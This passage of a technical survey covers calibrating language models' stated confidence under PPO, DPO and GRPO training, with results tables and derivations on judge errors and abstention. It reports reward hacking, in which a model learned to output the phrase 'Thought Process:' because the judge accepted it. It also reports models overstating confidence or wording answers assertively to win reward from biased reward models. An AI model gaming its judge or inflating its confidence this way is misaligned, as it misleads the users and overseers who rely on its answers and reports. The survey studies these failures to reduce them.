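Accuracy hardly changed, so the lower ECE comes from a change in stated confidence. But PPO-C's AUROC is almost the same as plain PPO's, and PPO-M's is lower.

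The other tests show the same pattern. These averages, calculated from the published results, cover six datasets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Llama3-8B ECE | Llama3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| Control with the old reward model | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
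| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Average accuracy was between 58.8% and 60.2% in every row. Compared with the control, both methods improved Llama's AUROC, so correcting the reward prevents the harm that a biased reward model causes when the model is asked for its confidence during training. Compared with plain PPO, though, AUROC barely changed for Llama and rose by at most 0.02 for Mistral. Both methods mainly lowered average confidence.

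Results on GSM8K support this reading. Without reasoning, Llama3-8B trained with PPO-C got only 10.5% of the problems right, but its ECE of 0.80 implies an average confidence of about 91%, higher than on CommonsenseQA, where it got 77% right. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model trained with PPO favoured a score of 10, while the one trained with PPO-M favoured 9.

Neither method reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with plain PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Increasing w in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2 lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining the two methods gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, about the same as with plain PPO. One reason may be that PPO-C removes the confidence score before the reward model can apply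 its training from PPO-M.

A more general objection is that a reward model has several biases at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one can redirect training towards others correlated with it, such as preferences for longer responses or agreement with the user. Under PPO-M, a language model might state lower confidence scores while its wording became more assertive. Neither ECE nor AUROC for the stated scores would measure the change in wording.

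### Correcting the pairs in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but its implicit reward can replace R in the PPO-M loss. Leng and colleagues call the result CDPO (calibrated DPO). CDPO adds w times the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss, where w is 1 for Llama3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-7B.

The two versions in each added term contain the same response, so its probability cancels, leaving only the probability that the model writes a high or low confidence score after it. The added terms therefore train the confidence score directly, with no reward model in between.

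Leng and colleagues started from models already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained these models further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The table gives averages over the same twelve tests as before.

| Training | Llama3-8B ECE | Llama3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 0.423 | 0.555 | 0.362 | 0.558 |
| Control with more DPO | 0.418 | 0.559 | 0.283 | 0.575 |
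| CDPO | 0.293 | 0.604 | 0.224 | 0.633 |

CDPO raised AUROC as well as lowering ECE, so it did teach the models something about which answers were right. AUROC rose most for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with reasoning, from 0.53 to 0.72. The extra pairs alone account for more than half of Mistral's fall in ECE but almost none of Llama's. CDPO's advantage over PPO-M may come from training the confidence figure directly, though the two experiments also started from different models.

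ECE and AUROC can still disagree. On science questions without reasoning, Mistral's control had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.52, while CDPO had 0.097 and 0.72. The control looks better calibrated, but CDPO's confidence scores are far more useful for finding errors. CDPO also lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on an object-counting task with reasoning, from 64.8% to 56.7%. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimize the method for DPO.

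Pairs that differ only in confidence can also be labeled in other ways. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), both responses make the same factual claims, and the preferred one is more confident on correct claims and less confident on incorrect ones, which requires checking each claim. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trains the stated confidence to match the model's token probabilities, without using correctness or quality, so any overconfidence in those probabilities would carry over to the stated confidence.

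### Fine-tuning after alignment

Correcting the reward for stated confidence doesn't stop preference training from sharpening token probabilities. Xiao and colleagues correct these probabilities after preference training, partly because developers often have access only to the final model. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is the supervised repair described earlier. It minimizes −log π(correct option) on multiple-choice questions, so it uses correct answers as labels and no preference labels.

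A simpler repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a single number chosen on questions with known answers. It can't change which option the model picks. The table compares the two repairs on questions similar to the training data. Ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the option the model picks. Classwise ECE also uses the probabilities of the other options. For example, among questions where the model gives option B a probability of 20%, B should be right 20% of the time.

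| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Classwise ECE, temperature scaling | Classwise ECE, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

In every model, CFT left the chosen option better calibrated than temperature scaling did, but temperature scaling was better across all the options. For someone who only needs to know whether to trust the model's answer, calibration on the chosen option matters more.

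CFT mostly preserved the effects of preference training. GPT-4 rated the response from after CFT better than the one from before it 46–52% of the time for three of the models and 62% of the time for OLMo 2.

For developers who also want higher accuracy, Xiao and colleagues propose a regularized version, RCFT, which also trains on the text of the questions. After each pass, it sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates the share of right answers in each bin. It then adds a penalty for the squared difference between the model's confidence and that share. With the penalty alone, the model ended up guessing at random, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE near zero, so the penalty has to be combined with a reward for right answers, as the Brier score is in RLCR.

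RCFT made the Tulu model more accurate than CFT did but left it with a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Xiao and colleagues explain this with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, fine-tuning can improve calibration without reducing accuracy, but above it some calibration error is unavoidable. They don't explain how to calculate the threshold for a given architecture, so developers can't use it to predict the trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

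### Adding a calibration loss to DPO

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent the damage during DPO instead of repairing it later. DPO constrains only the relative probabilities of two responses, so they add a loss on the probability of each token. If c is the model's confidence in its most likely token, the added loss is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c,

where z estimates whether that token is right. A plain 1 or 0 would give no gradient, so they set z = σ(probability of the correct token − probability of its strongest rival). This lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and it is above 0.5 when the model favours the correct token. For the rejected response, the target is 1 − z.

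Parikh and colleagues took their labels from known answers. They sampled several responses to each question from a DeepSeek model and paired those that matched the known answer with those that didn't. Two of their datasets record preferences, which they turned into multiple-choice questions, such as which of two summaries people chose. For those questions, the "correct" answer is the one that agrees with the recorded preference.

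They justify the loss by proving that ECE can't exceed the average absolute gap between confidence and outcome. But minimizing that gap doesn't produce calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 60%, its ECE is 0 and its average gap is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it states 100%, its ECE is 0.4 but its average gap is only 0.4. The absolute gap favours the overconfident model because, unlike the squared gap in the Brier score, it isn't a proper scoring rule.

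ECE nevertheless fell when they trained Qwen3-4B. They trained separately on each of five datasets, and the table averages the results. "DPO with cross-entropy" replaces the CATTO loss with the cross-entropy between c and z.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 0.251 |
| DPO | 70.0% | 0.250 |
| DPO, then RCFT | 69.2% | 0.229 |
| DPO with cross-entropy | 69.5% | 0.221 |
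| DPO with CATTO | 70.5% | 0.212 |

The reversed target may explain the improvement, since it lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it favours in rejected responses. Shorter training may also have helped, because longer DPO training can itself increase confident errors. The CATTO models were trained for two passes over 500 preference pairs, and the plain DPO models for six. CATTO's advantage over the cross-entropy version was 0.005 to 0.017 on each dataset, mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. CATTO took 76 to 135 minutes per dataset, while RCFT took 1,410 to 2,909.

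Parikh and colleagues also trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets, where average ECE was 0.279 with DPO and 0.222 with CATTO. These figures are hard to interpret because the models performed badly. Every method chose correctly between two summaries less than 30% of the time, although random guessing would give 50%.

The CATTO paper doesn't report AUROC, but another test gives some evidence about discrimination. The model answered each question eight times, and a program kept the answer with the highest token probability. Average accuracy was 66.5% with DPO, 72.4% with the cross-entropy version and 76.2% with CATTO. CATTO's probabilities were therefore better for picking out a correct answer from several attempts at the same question, which is a different task from telling which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

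## The case for training confidence separately from the answer

RLCR, abstention credit and PPO-C all give the whole response a single reward. Under GRPO, that reward becomes one advantage for every token, so a badly chosen confidence figure also makes the reasoning before it less likely. Some researchers think the mistake is using a single reward, whichever label it is based on, so they reward the answer and the confidence separately and apply each reward only to its own tokens.

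### Two rewards and a mask

In a group of eight wrong answers under RLCR, seven might have a stated confidence of 80% and one a stated confidence of 70%, giving rewards of −0.64 and −0.49. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 70% response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer gets in a group of eight under a 0/1 reward. Training then reinforces every token in that response, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Without the division, the advantage is only 0.13.

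DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the method of Ma and colleagues, avoids this in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence figure between 0 and 1.
2. A checker gives the answer 1 or 0. The confidence figure gets a second reward, which is minus its distance from a target.
3. Each reward gets its own advantage, using its own group average and standard deviation.
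4. A mask applies the first advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the second only to the tokens after it.

In the example, the reasoning would get no update, because all eight answers are equally wrong.

The target is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate of its group. The success rate is steadier, since the average of eight outcomes has one-eighth the variance of a single outcome. But it is the same for every answer in the group, so the model can't learn from it which of those answers are right. The table shows the effect of the weight on Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

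| Weight on the group's success rate | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 (DCPO) | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

If the two rewards were fully separate, the confidence target wouldn't affect accuracy. The accuracy differences of up to 2.4 percentage points may be noise between training runs, but they may also reflect a limit of the method, which separates tokens with a mask but uses the same weights to produce both the answer and the confidence.

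Tan and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 0.8 has the smallest average distance from these targets, so the reward favours overconfidence. At a success rate of 40%, the best confidence to state is 0.2, which is underconfident. Squaring the distance would fix both cases, because the best confidence would then be the average target, 0.6 or 0.4. Ma and colleagues' optimality theorem for separate training assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

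### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues also argue that a combined reward must struggle because its two goals pull in opposite directions. Their proposition concerns a single question. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence of a response. Averaging over all the responses the model might give, R becomes its accuracy A and φ becomes its confidence C. A calibration loss l(C, A) increases as C rises further above A. The proposition makes two main assumptions:

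- The model is overconfident, so C is greater than A.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.

The inner product of the gradients for accuracy and for calibration is then

−(∂l/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative. (It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the model's output probabilities.) The step that raises accuracy fastest makes right responses more likely. Those responses have higher confidence, so C rises too.

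However, the proof holds A fixed inside the calibration loss, although the same step raises A. Let D be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. By the same calculation, a step that raises accuracy by 1 point raises average confidence by D points, and D can't exceed 1. If a model is right half the time and its confidence is 95% on right responses and 85% on wrong ones, D is 0.1. Raising its accuracy by 1 point then shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to 39.1. So if the loss depends only on that gap, higher accuracy improves calibration. The conflict exists only when the target stays fixed, for instance when developers train a model towards success rates they measured earlier.

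The proposition also fits token probabilities better than written confidence. If φ is the probability of the response itself, the model can lower its average confidence only by moving probability away from the responses it favours, which are more often right. A written figure comes after the answer, so the model can lower it and leave the answer alone. The second assumption is doubtful for written figures as well. After GRPO, the average AUROC of Qwen3-8B was 0.749 for token probabilities but only 0.532 for written confidence, barely better than chance. (These figures compare answers to different questions, whereas the assumption concerns answers to the same one.)

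RLCR's formula implies a different conflict between calibration and accuracy. The incentive to answer correctly is weakest when the model's stated confidence is low, as a calibrated model's is on hard questions. RLCR should therefore reduce a calibrated model's accuracy on those questions, but it shouldn't reduce an overconfident model's accuracy.

### The dispute over accuracy

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and code. Plain GRPO affected token probabilities and written confidence differently. Qwen3-8B's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This appears to refer to token probabilities, because the overconfidence reported with it (0.312 before training and 0.362 after) matches the paper's token-probability figures. For written confidence, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose, but AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532.

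DCPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of written confidence to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. The table compares DCPO with RLCR, using averages over five mathematics tests or three code tests.

| Model and tests | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.140 | 0.135 |
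| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.186 | 0.175 |

RLCR achieves most of the reduction in ECE that DCPO does. But DCPO is more accurate than RLCR, by 4.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its confidence scores better distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, for example, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR.

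Part of the accuracy gap between GRPO and RLCR comes from the prompt. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when prompted only for an answer, but 57.4% when also prompted for a confidence figure, as RLCR and DCPO were. Comparing the models on the second prompt is still slightly unfair, because the GRPO model wasn't trained on it.

Other researchers found that a combined reward costs little or no accuracy:

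| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy, 0/1 reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 32.8% |
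| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 24.1% |

Difficulty explains some of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B lost almost nothing on MATH-500, which was easy for it, and a lot on the AIME problems. On BigMath, Tan and colleagues measured a loss of 0.1 points on the easiest third of the problems and 1.1 points on the hardest third. But DeepMath was about as hard for their model as the 2024 AIME was for Qwen3-8B, and their model lost 1.8 points while Qwen3-8B lost 9.7. The AIME figures are also noisy because each year's competition has only 30 problems.

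The training setups differed too. Ma and colleagues define GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which the other two groups left out. As the example of eight wrong answers shows, this division can turn a small difference in confidence into a full-sized update to the reasoning. Ma and colleagues' main runs lasted only about 120 steps, so RLCR may also have needed more time. They tested on competitions outside the training data, whereas Tan and colleagues tested on held-out questions from the datasets they trained on.

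### A closer comparison

In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) compared combined and separate rewards with the same prompts, checker and settings, and without the division. Their method also gives each block of text its own advantage, and it scores confidence with the Brier score.

Pavlenko and colleagues focus on what the reward for confidence should be compared with. Suppose a group has four right answers at 90% confidence, three wrong answers at 60% and one wrong answer at 40%. As rewards, their Brier scores are −0.01, −0.36 and −0.16, and the average over all eight answers is −0.16. Measured against that average, the 40% figure gets an advantage of zero, although it is the best confidence given for a wrong answer. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore use an outcome-conditioned baseline, which compares right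 answers only with right answers and wrong answers only with wrong ones. The four wrong answers average −0.31, so the 40% figure gets an advantage of +0.15. This method needs groups with several answers of each kind, because a lone right or wrong answer is its own average and its confidence gets no update.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after 512 training steps.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | AIME 2023–25 accuracy | AIME 2023–25 ECE |
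|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 75.0% | 0.043 | 88.9% | 0.037 | 9.4% | 0.092 |
| Separate, outcome-conditioned baseline | 75.1% | 0.032 | 89.7% | 0.039 | 9.5% | 0.126 |
| Separate, group average | 72.7% | 0.020 | 87.8% | 0.030 | 8.2% | 0.094 |

Separation did not clearly improve accuracy here. The version that uses a group average, as DCPO does, was less accurate than RLCR on all three tests. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, got 68.7% right on MATH-500 with RLCR and 67.9% with the outcome-conditioned baseline, though the baseline lowered its ECE from 0.059 to 0.030.

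These results are evidence against the claim that a combined reward necessarily harms accuracy, but they aren't conclusive. The comparison has no model trained on correctness alone, and only about 9% of the AIME problems were solved, so accuracy had little room to fall. By contrast, when Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. But their confidence reward isn't the Brier score, so RLCR may not behave the same way.

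A decisive experiment would use the same model, dataset, prompt and Brier score throughout. It would test combined and separate rewards, each with and without the division, and include a control with a 0/1 reward. Each version would need several long runs, with accuracy reported by problem difficulty. If RLCR lost accuracy only with the division, developers could drop the division. If RLCR also lost accuracy on hard problems without the division, and training with separate rewards didn't, the case for separation would be much stronger.

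Separation has a clearer advantage in the choice of scoring rule. When Pavlenko and colleagues put the logarithmic score into a combined reward, the model often stopped answering and stated very low confidence. With separate rewards, the same score gave 69.7% accuracy on MATH-500 after 512 steps and 76.7% after 1,024, with an ECE of 0.03. The answer tokens get only the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one. The scoring rule therefore only has to favor honest confidence and no longer has to discourage deliberate errors.

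### The token that states the decision

Training confidence separately can also help when a token's probability is used as the measure of confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks with a fixed list of options, such as judging whether a prompt is safe. The model reasons, then gives its choice in a single decision token, whose probability serves as its confidence.

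They first checked whether reinforcement learning had any well-calibrated responses to reinforce. Before training, they sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to nearly 100% of these responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The decision changed in 92–100% of cases, and its probability stayed close to 1.

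Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't convey the model's uncertainty. The swap is good evidence that the decision follows the reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the small remaining differences in probability can rank answers. It also doesn't rule out useful information in the reasoning itself. Li and colleagues found that confidence in finished solutions was informative after GRPO.

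The proposed remedy excludes the decision token from GRPO and trains it with cross-entropy instead. The target assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen option if the decision is right, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it is wrong. The table averages results for the three models on four datasets, two of which were not in the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
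| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a separate loss for the decision token | 86.3% | 0.085 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the last two rows, so it can't explain the fall in ECE. The largest single fall was 8.4 points, from 0.244 to 0.160.

Even with perfect training, this loss would leave some overconfidence because it spreads the target evenly across all options when the decision is wrong. If a decision among K options is right with probability p, its average target is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options and p = 0.9, that is 0.95. On the content moderation data used for training, the models were right 88–90% of the time, which implies an overconfidence of 5 to 6 points. Their ECE was 0.07 to 0.09. The even spread keeps the chosen option's probability from falling below the others', since the decision would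 then contradict the reasoning.

### What needs a checker

The parts of these methods differ in what they require:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mask | A program that can find the confidence tokens |
| Reward for the answer tokens | Any score, from a checker or a reward model |
| Group success rate as a target | A correctness label for every sampled answer |
| Outcome-conditioned baseline | A label that sorts the answers into groups |
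| Even spread for wrong decisions | A correctness label and a fixed list of options |

The mask would work in preference training because it depends only on the format of the response. None of these experiments used it with a reward model. In principle, on questions with known answers, a reward model could score the answer and a checker could supply the label for the confidence.

The mask alone wouldn't remove the reward model's bias towards high confidence. If the reward model's input includes the confidence figure, reasoning that tends to precede high figures still gets more reward. The program would have to remove the figure before scoring, as PPO-C does. Confident wording inside the answer is harder to deal with, because no marker separates it from the content. Pavlenko and colleagues warn that the rewards may interfere again where the boundaries between blocks are unclear.

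### Training in successive stages

Developers often run preference training and verifiable-reward training one after the other, so the second stage has to preserve calibration from the first. Excluding the confidence tokens from the later reward isn't enough to ensure this. GRPO with a plain 0/1 reward lowered the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's written confidence, even though that reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. A preference stage that masks the confidence tokens could do similar damage through the shared weights. It could also change how often the model is right, which would make the earlier confidence figures out of date.

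One alternative is to train calibration last. Ma and colleagues did this by taking the GRPO model at step 120 and training it for another 80 steps on the Brier score alone. In their ablation without simultaneous calibration training, accuracy was 56.3% and ECE was 0.223, both worse than with DCPO. Both stages used correctness labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about switching from preference training to training on checkable answers.

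A more promising approach would be to keep the separate confidence reward in every stage. During preference training, developers could mix in questions with known answers and train the confidence figure on those. This is an inference from how the methods work. To test it, researchers could train one model in both orders, with and without the confidence reward in each stage, and measure ECE and AUROC after every stage. Measuring abstention would not be a substitute, because a model can learn to decline unanswerable questions and still overstate its confidence on questions it does answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that AbstentionBench covers the stages of Tulu 3's training, but its questions are unanswerable.

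Training confidence separately does less to protect token probabilities, because DPO directly changes the probabilities of the response's tokens. Developers could exempt a single decision token, as Yaldiz and colleagues do in GRPO, but a letter or an essay has no such token.

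## Moving scoring rules and abstention credit to preference labels

Scoring rules and abstention credit need correctness labels, which preference training rarely has. To use either fix there, a developer has to get the label from a judge model that passes or fails each response, or from a reward model's score.

The reward formulas determine which behaviour earns the most reward. The results up to the subsection on abstention credit are derived from those formulas, and no published study seems to have tested them by training a model. The closest experiments are described after the derivations.

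### A judge in place of the checker

Suppose a judge supplies the label a for RLCR, with a = 1 if the judge passes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then a − (q − a)². If the judge passes the answer with probability m, the expected reward is 2mq − q², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals m. The proof that RLCR rewards honesty holds whatever a label of 1 stands for. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both give this general form, in which the best confidence to state is the label's expected value.

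If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability

m = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

A model that is right 60% of the time therefore learns to output 70% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated to the judge's labels but 10 points above its accuracy. The error changes with difficulty. The model outputs 50% confidence when it is right 20% of the time, 80% when it is right 80% of the time, and about 88% when it is right 95% of the time.

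*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. The table applies the same calculation to some of the error rates it reports. The last two columns are derived, not measured.

| Source of the label | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Confidence learned when 20% are right | Confidence learned when 60% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 40% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
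| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 44% | 64% |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 18% | 54% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, used to pass or fail answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 14% | 37% |

The rule-based checker rejects right answers written in an unexpected form, which makes the model slightly underconfident. Verifiable-reward training therefore also skews the model's confidence, but usually less than preference training does and in the opposite direction.

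If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, stated confidence still rises with the true probability, so AUROC doesn't fall. A developer who knows both error rates can also recover the true probability. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a stated confidence of 70% converts to (0.7 − 0.4)/0.5 = 60%. But real judges' error rates vary, so no single conversion can correct for them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

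A model can also learn what makes a judge pass wrong answers. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Under RLCR with this judge, the best policy would be to write the phrase and state a confidence equal to its pass rate, which would give an ECE of zero against the judge's labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their correction uses audits to check whether some answers are actually correct.

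The same judge shifts the threshold for abstaining. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a model should answer when its chance of a favourable label is above t. With this judge, it should answer when 0.4 + 0.5p > t, or p > (t − 0.4)/0.5.

| Threshold the developer sets | Chance of being right above which the model answers |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or lower | 0 (it always answers) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 |
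| 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 or higher | 1 (it never answers) |

A threshold of 0.65 thus acts like one of 0.5. TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which set the threshold at 0.5, would teach the model to answer even when it has little more than a 20% chance of being right. This assumes that a program recognizes abstentions, so the judge's errors affect only the scoring of answers.

These figures all describe the best policy, which training doesn't always reach. For example, *Direct Confidence Alignment* used DPO on preference pairs to train models to state a confidence that matches their token probability. The average gap between the two fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral-7B.

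### A label for "better" instead of "correct"

The judge in the example is at least meant to assess correctness, whereas a preference label records only which answer a labeller preferred. Suppose labellers always prefer a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise choose at random, and that both answers come from the same model. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, by symmetry. A scoring rule that uses "preferred" as its label then teaches the model to state 50% confidence on every question, easy or hard.

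A model that can recognize its right answers would learn to be most confident in them on the hardest questions. If p is the model's chance of getting a question right, a right answer beats every wrong one and half of the other right ones, so it wins with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. That is 95% on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 55% on one it gets right 90% of the time.

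Comparing every answer with one from a fixed opponent avoids this reversal. If the opponent is right 60% of the time, an answer that is right with probability p wins with probability 0.5 + (p − 0.6)/2, which is 35% for p = 0.3 and 65% for p = 0.9. These win rates rank the answers correctly but are too close to 50%. To recover p from them, the developer has to know how often the opponent is right, which requires correctness labels.

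### When the judge sees the confidence figure

Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer high stated confidence on good and bad responses alike. A simple way to represent this bias is to let the judge pass an answer with probability p + bq, where b is the strength of the bias. The expected RLCR reward becomes

2(p + bq)q − q² = 2pq − (1 − 2b)q².

Its derivative, 2p − 2(1 − 2b)q, is zero at

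q = p/(1 − 2b).

With b = 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by stating 75%. The formula holds when b is below 0.5 and the pass probability is below 1, with q capped at 100%.

| Bias b | Best confidence to state when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% |
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 100% |

At b = 0.1 the judge passes 67.5% of the answers stated with 75% confidence, so the model is overconfident even about the judge's verdict. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast can't influence the outcome. Here stating higher confidence makes a pass more likely, and under RLCR a pass also earns the correctness reward.

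Judges can also be biased against expressed certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that, in a test of instruction-following, language model judges preferred neutral wording to wording that stressed certainty. If a judge were similarly biased against high numerical confidence, training on its labels would make the model underconfident.

If a program removes the confidence figure before the judge reads the answer, as PPO-C does, the term bq drops out of the pass probability. The best figure is then p again, or m if the judge makes other errors. This fix takes little work and doesn't require an estimate of b.

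Hiding the stated confidence from the judge doesn't help with confident wording in the answer itself, though. Suppose assertive wording raises an answer's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The model then earns more reward by writing assertively, and an answer that is right 60% of the time passes 70% of the time. The model therefore scores best by stating 70% confidence instead of 60%.

### Abstention credit and the missing zero

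A reward model trained on preference pairs causes another problem for abstention credit, because its scores have no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't determine c, which can differ between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a single score can't be interpreted as a probability without a further calibration step.

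A fixed credit of 0 for abstaining works only if 0 lies between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer. The table shows three reward models with the same loss on pairs of answers to one prompt.

| Constant c | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best policy when abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | Answer if the chance of being right is above 1/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Always answer |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | Never answer |

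GRPO doesn't solve this problem. It subtracts the group's average reward, which removes c only if every reward in the group includes it, and the fixed credit doesn't include c.

A developer could instead let the reward model score "I don't know" like any other response. The constant then cancels, but the labellers' preferences determine the threshold. Suppose they prefer a right answer to an abstention 90% of the time and an abstention to a wrong answer 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a right answer then scores log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points above abstaining, and a wrong answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points below it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected reward when 2.20p > 0.41(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.16. If labellers preferred abstentions to wrong answers 90% of the time, the threshold would be 0.5. If they usually preferred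 the wrong answer, perhaps because they didn't notice the mistake, the model would never gain by abstaining.

This also requires training pairs that compare abstentions with answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only between items, or kinds of items, linked by similar training comparisons. If a reward model wasn't trained on any pairs that compare an abstention with an answer, the preference data doesn't support the score it gives the abstention.

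Scoring rules have trouble with the missing zero too, because they need a label between 0 and 1. Passing the reward through the function σ produces a number in that range, but not a probability of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They got 0.90 where the true share of right answers was 0.47. A language model trained with the Brier score on these labels would learn to state about 90% confidence.

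### Confidence that follows a reward model's ranking

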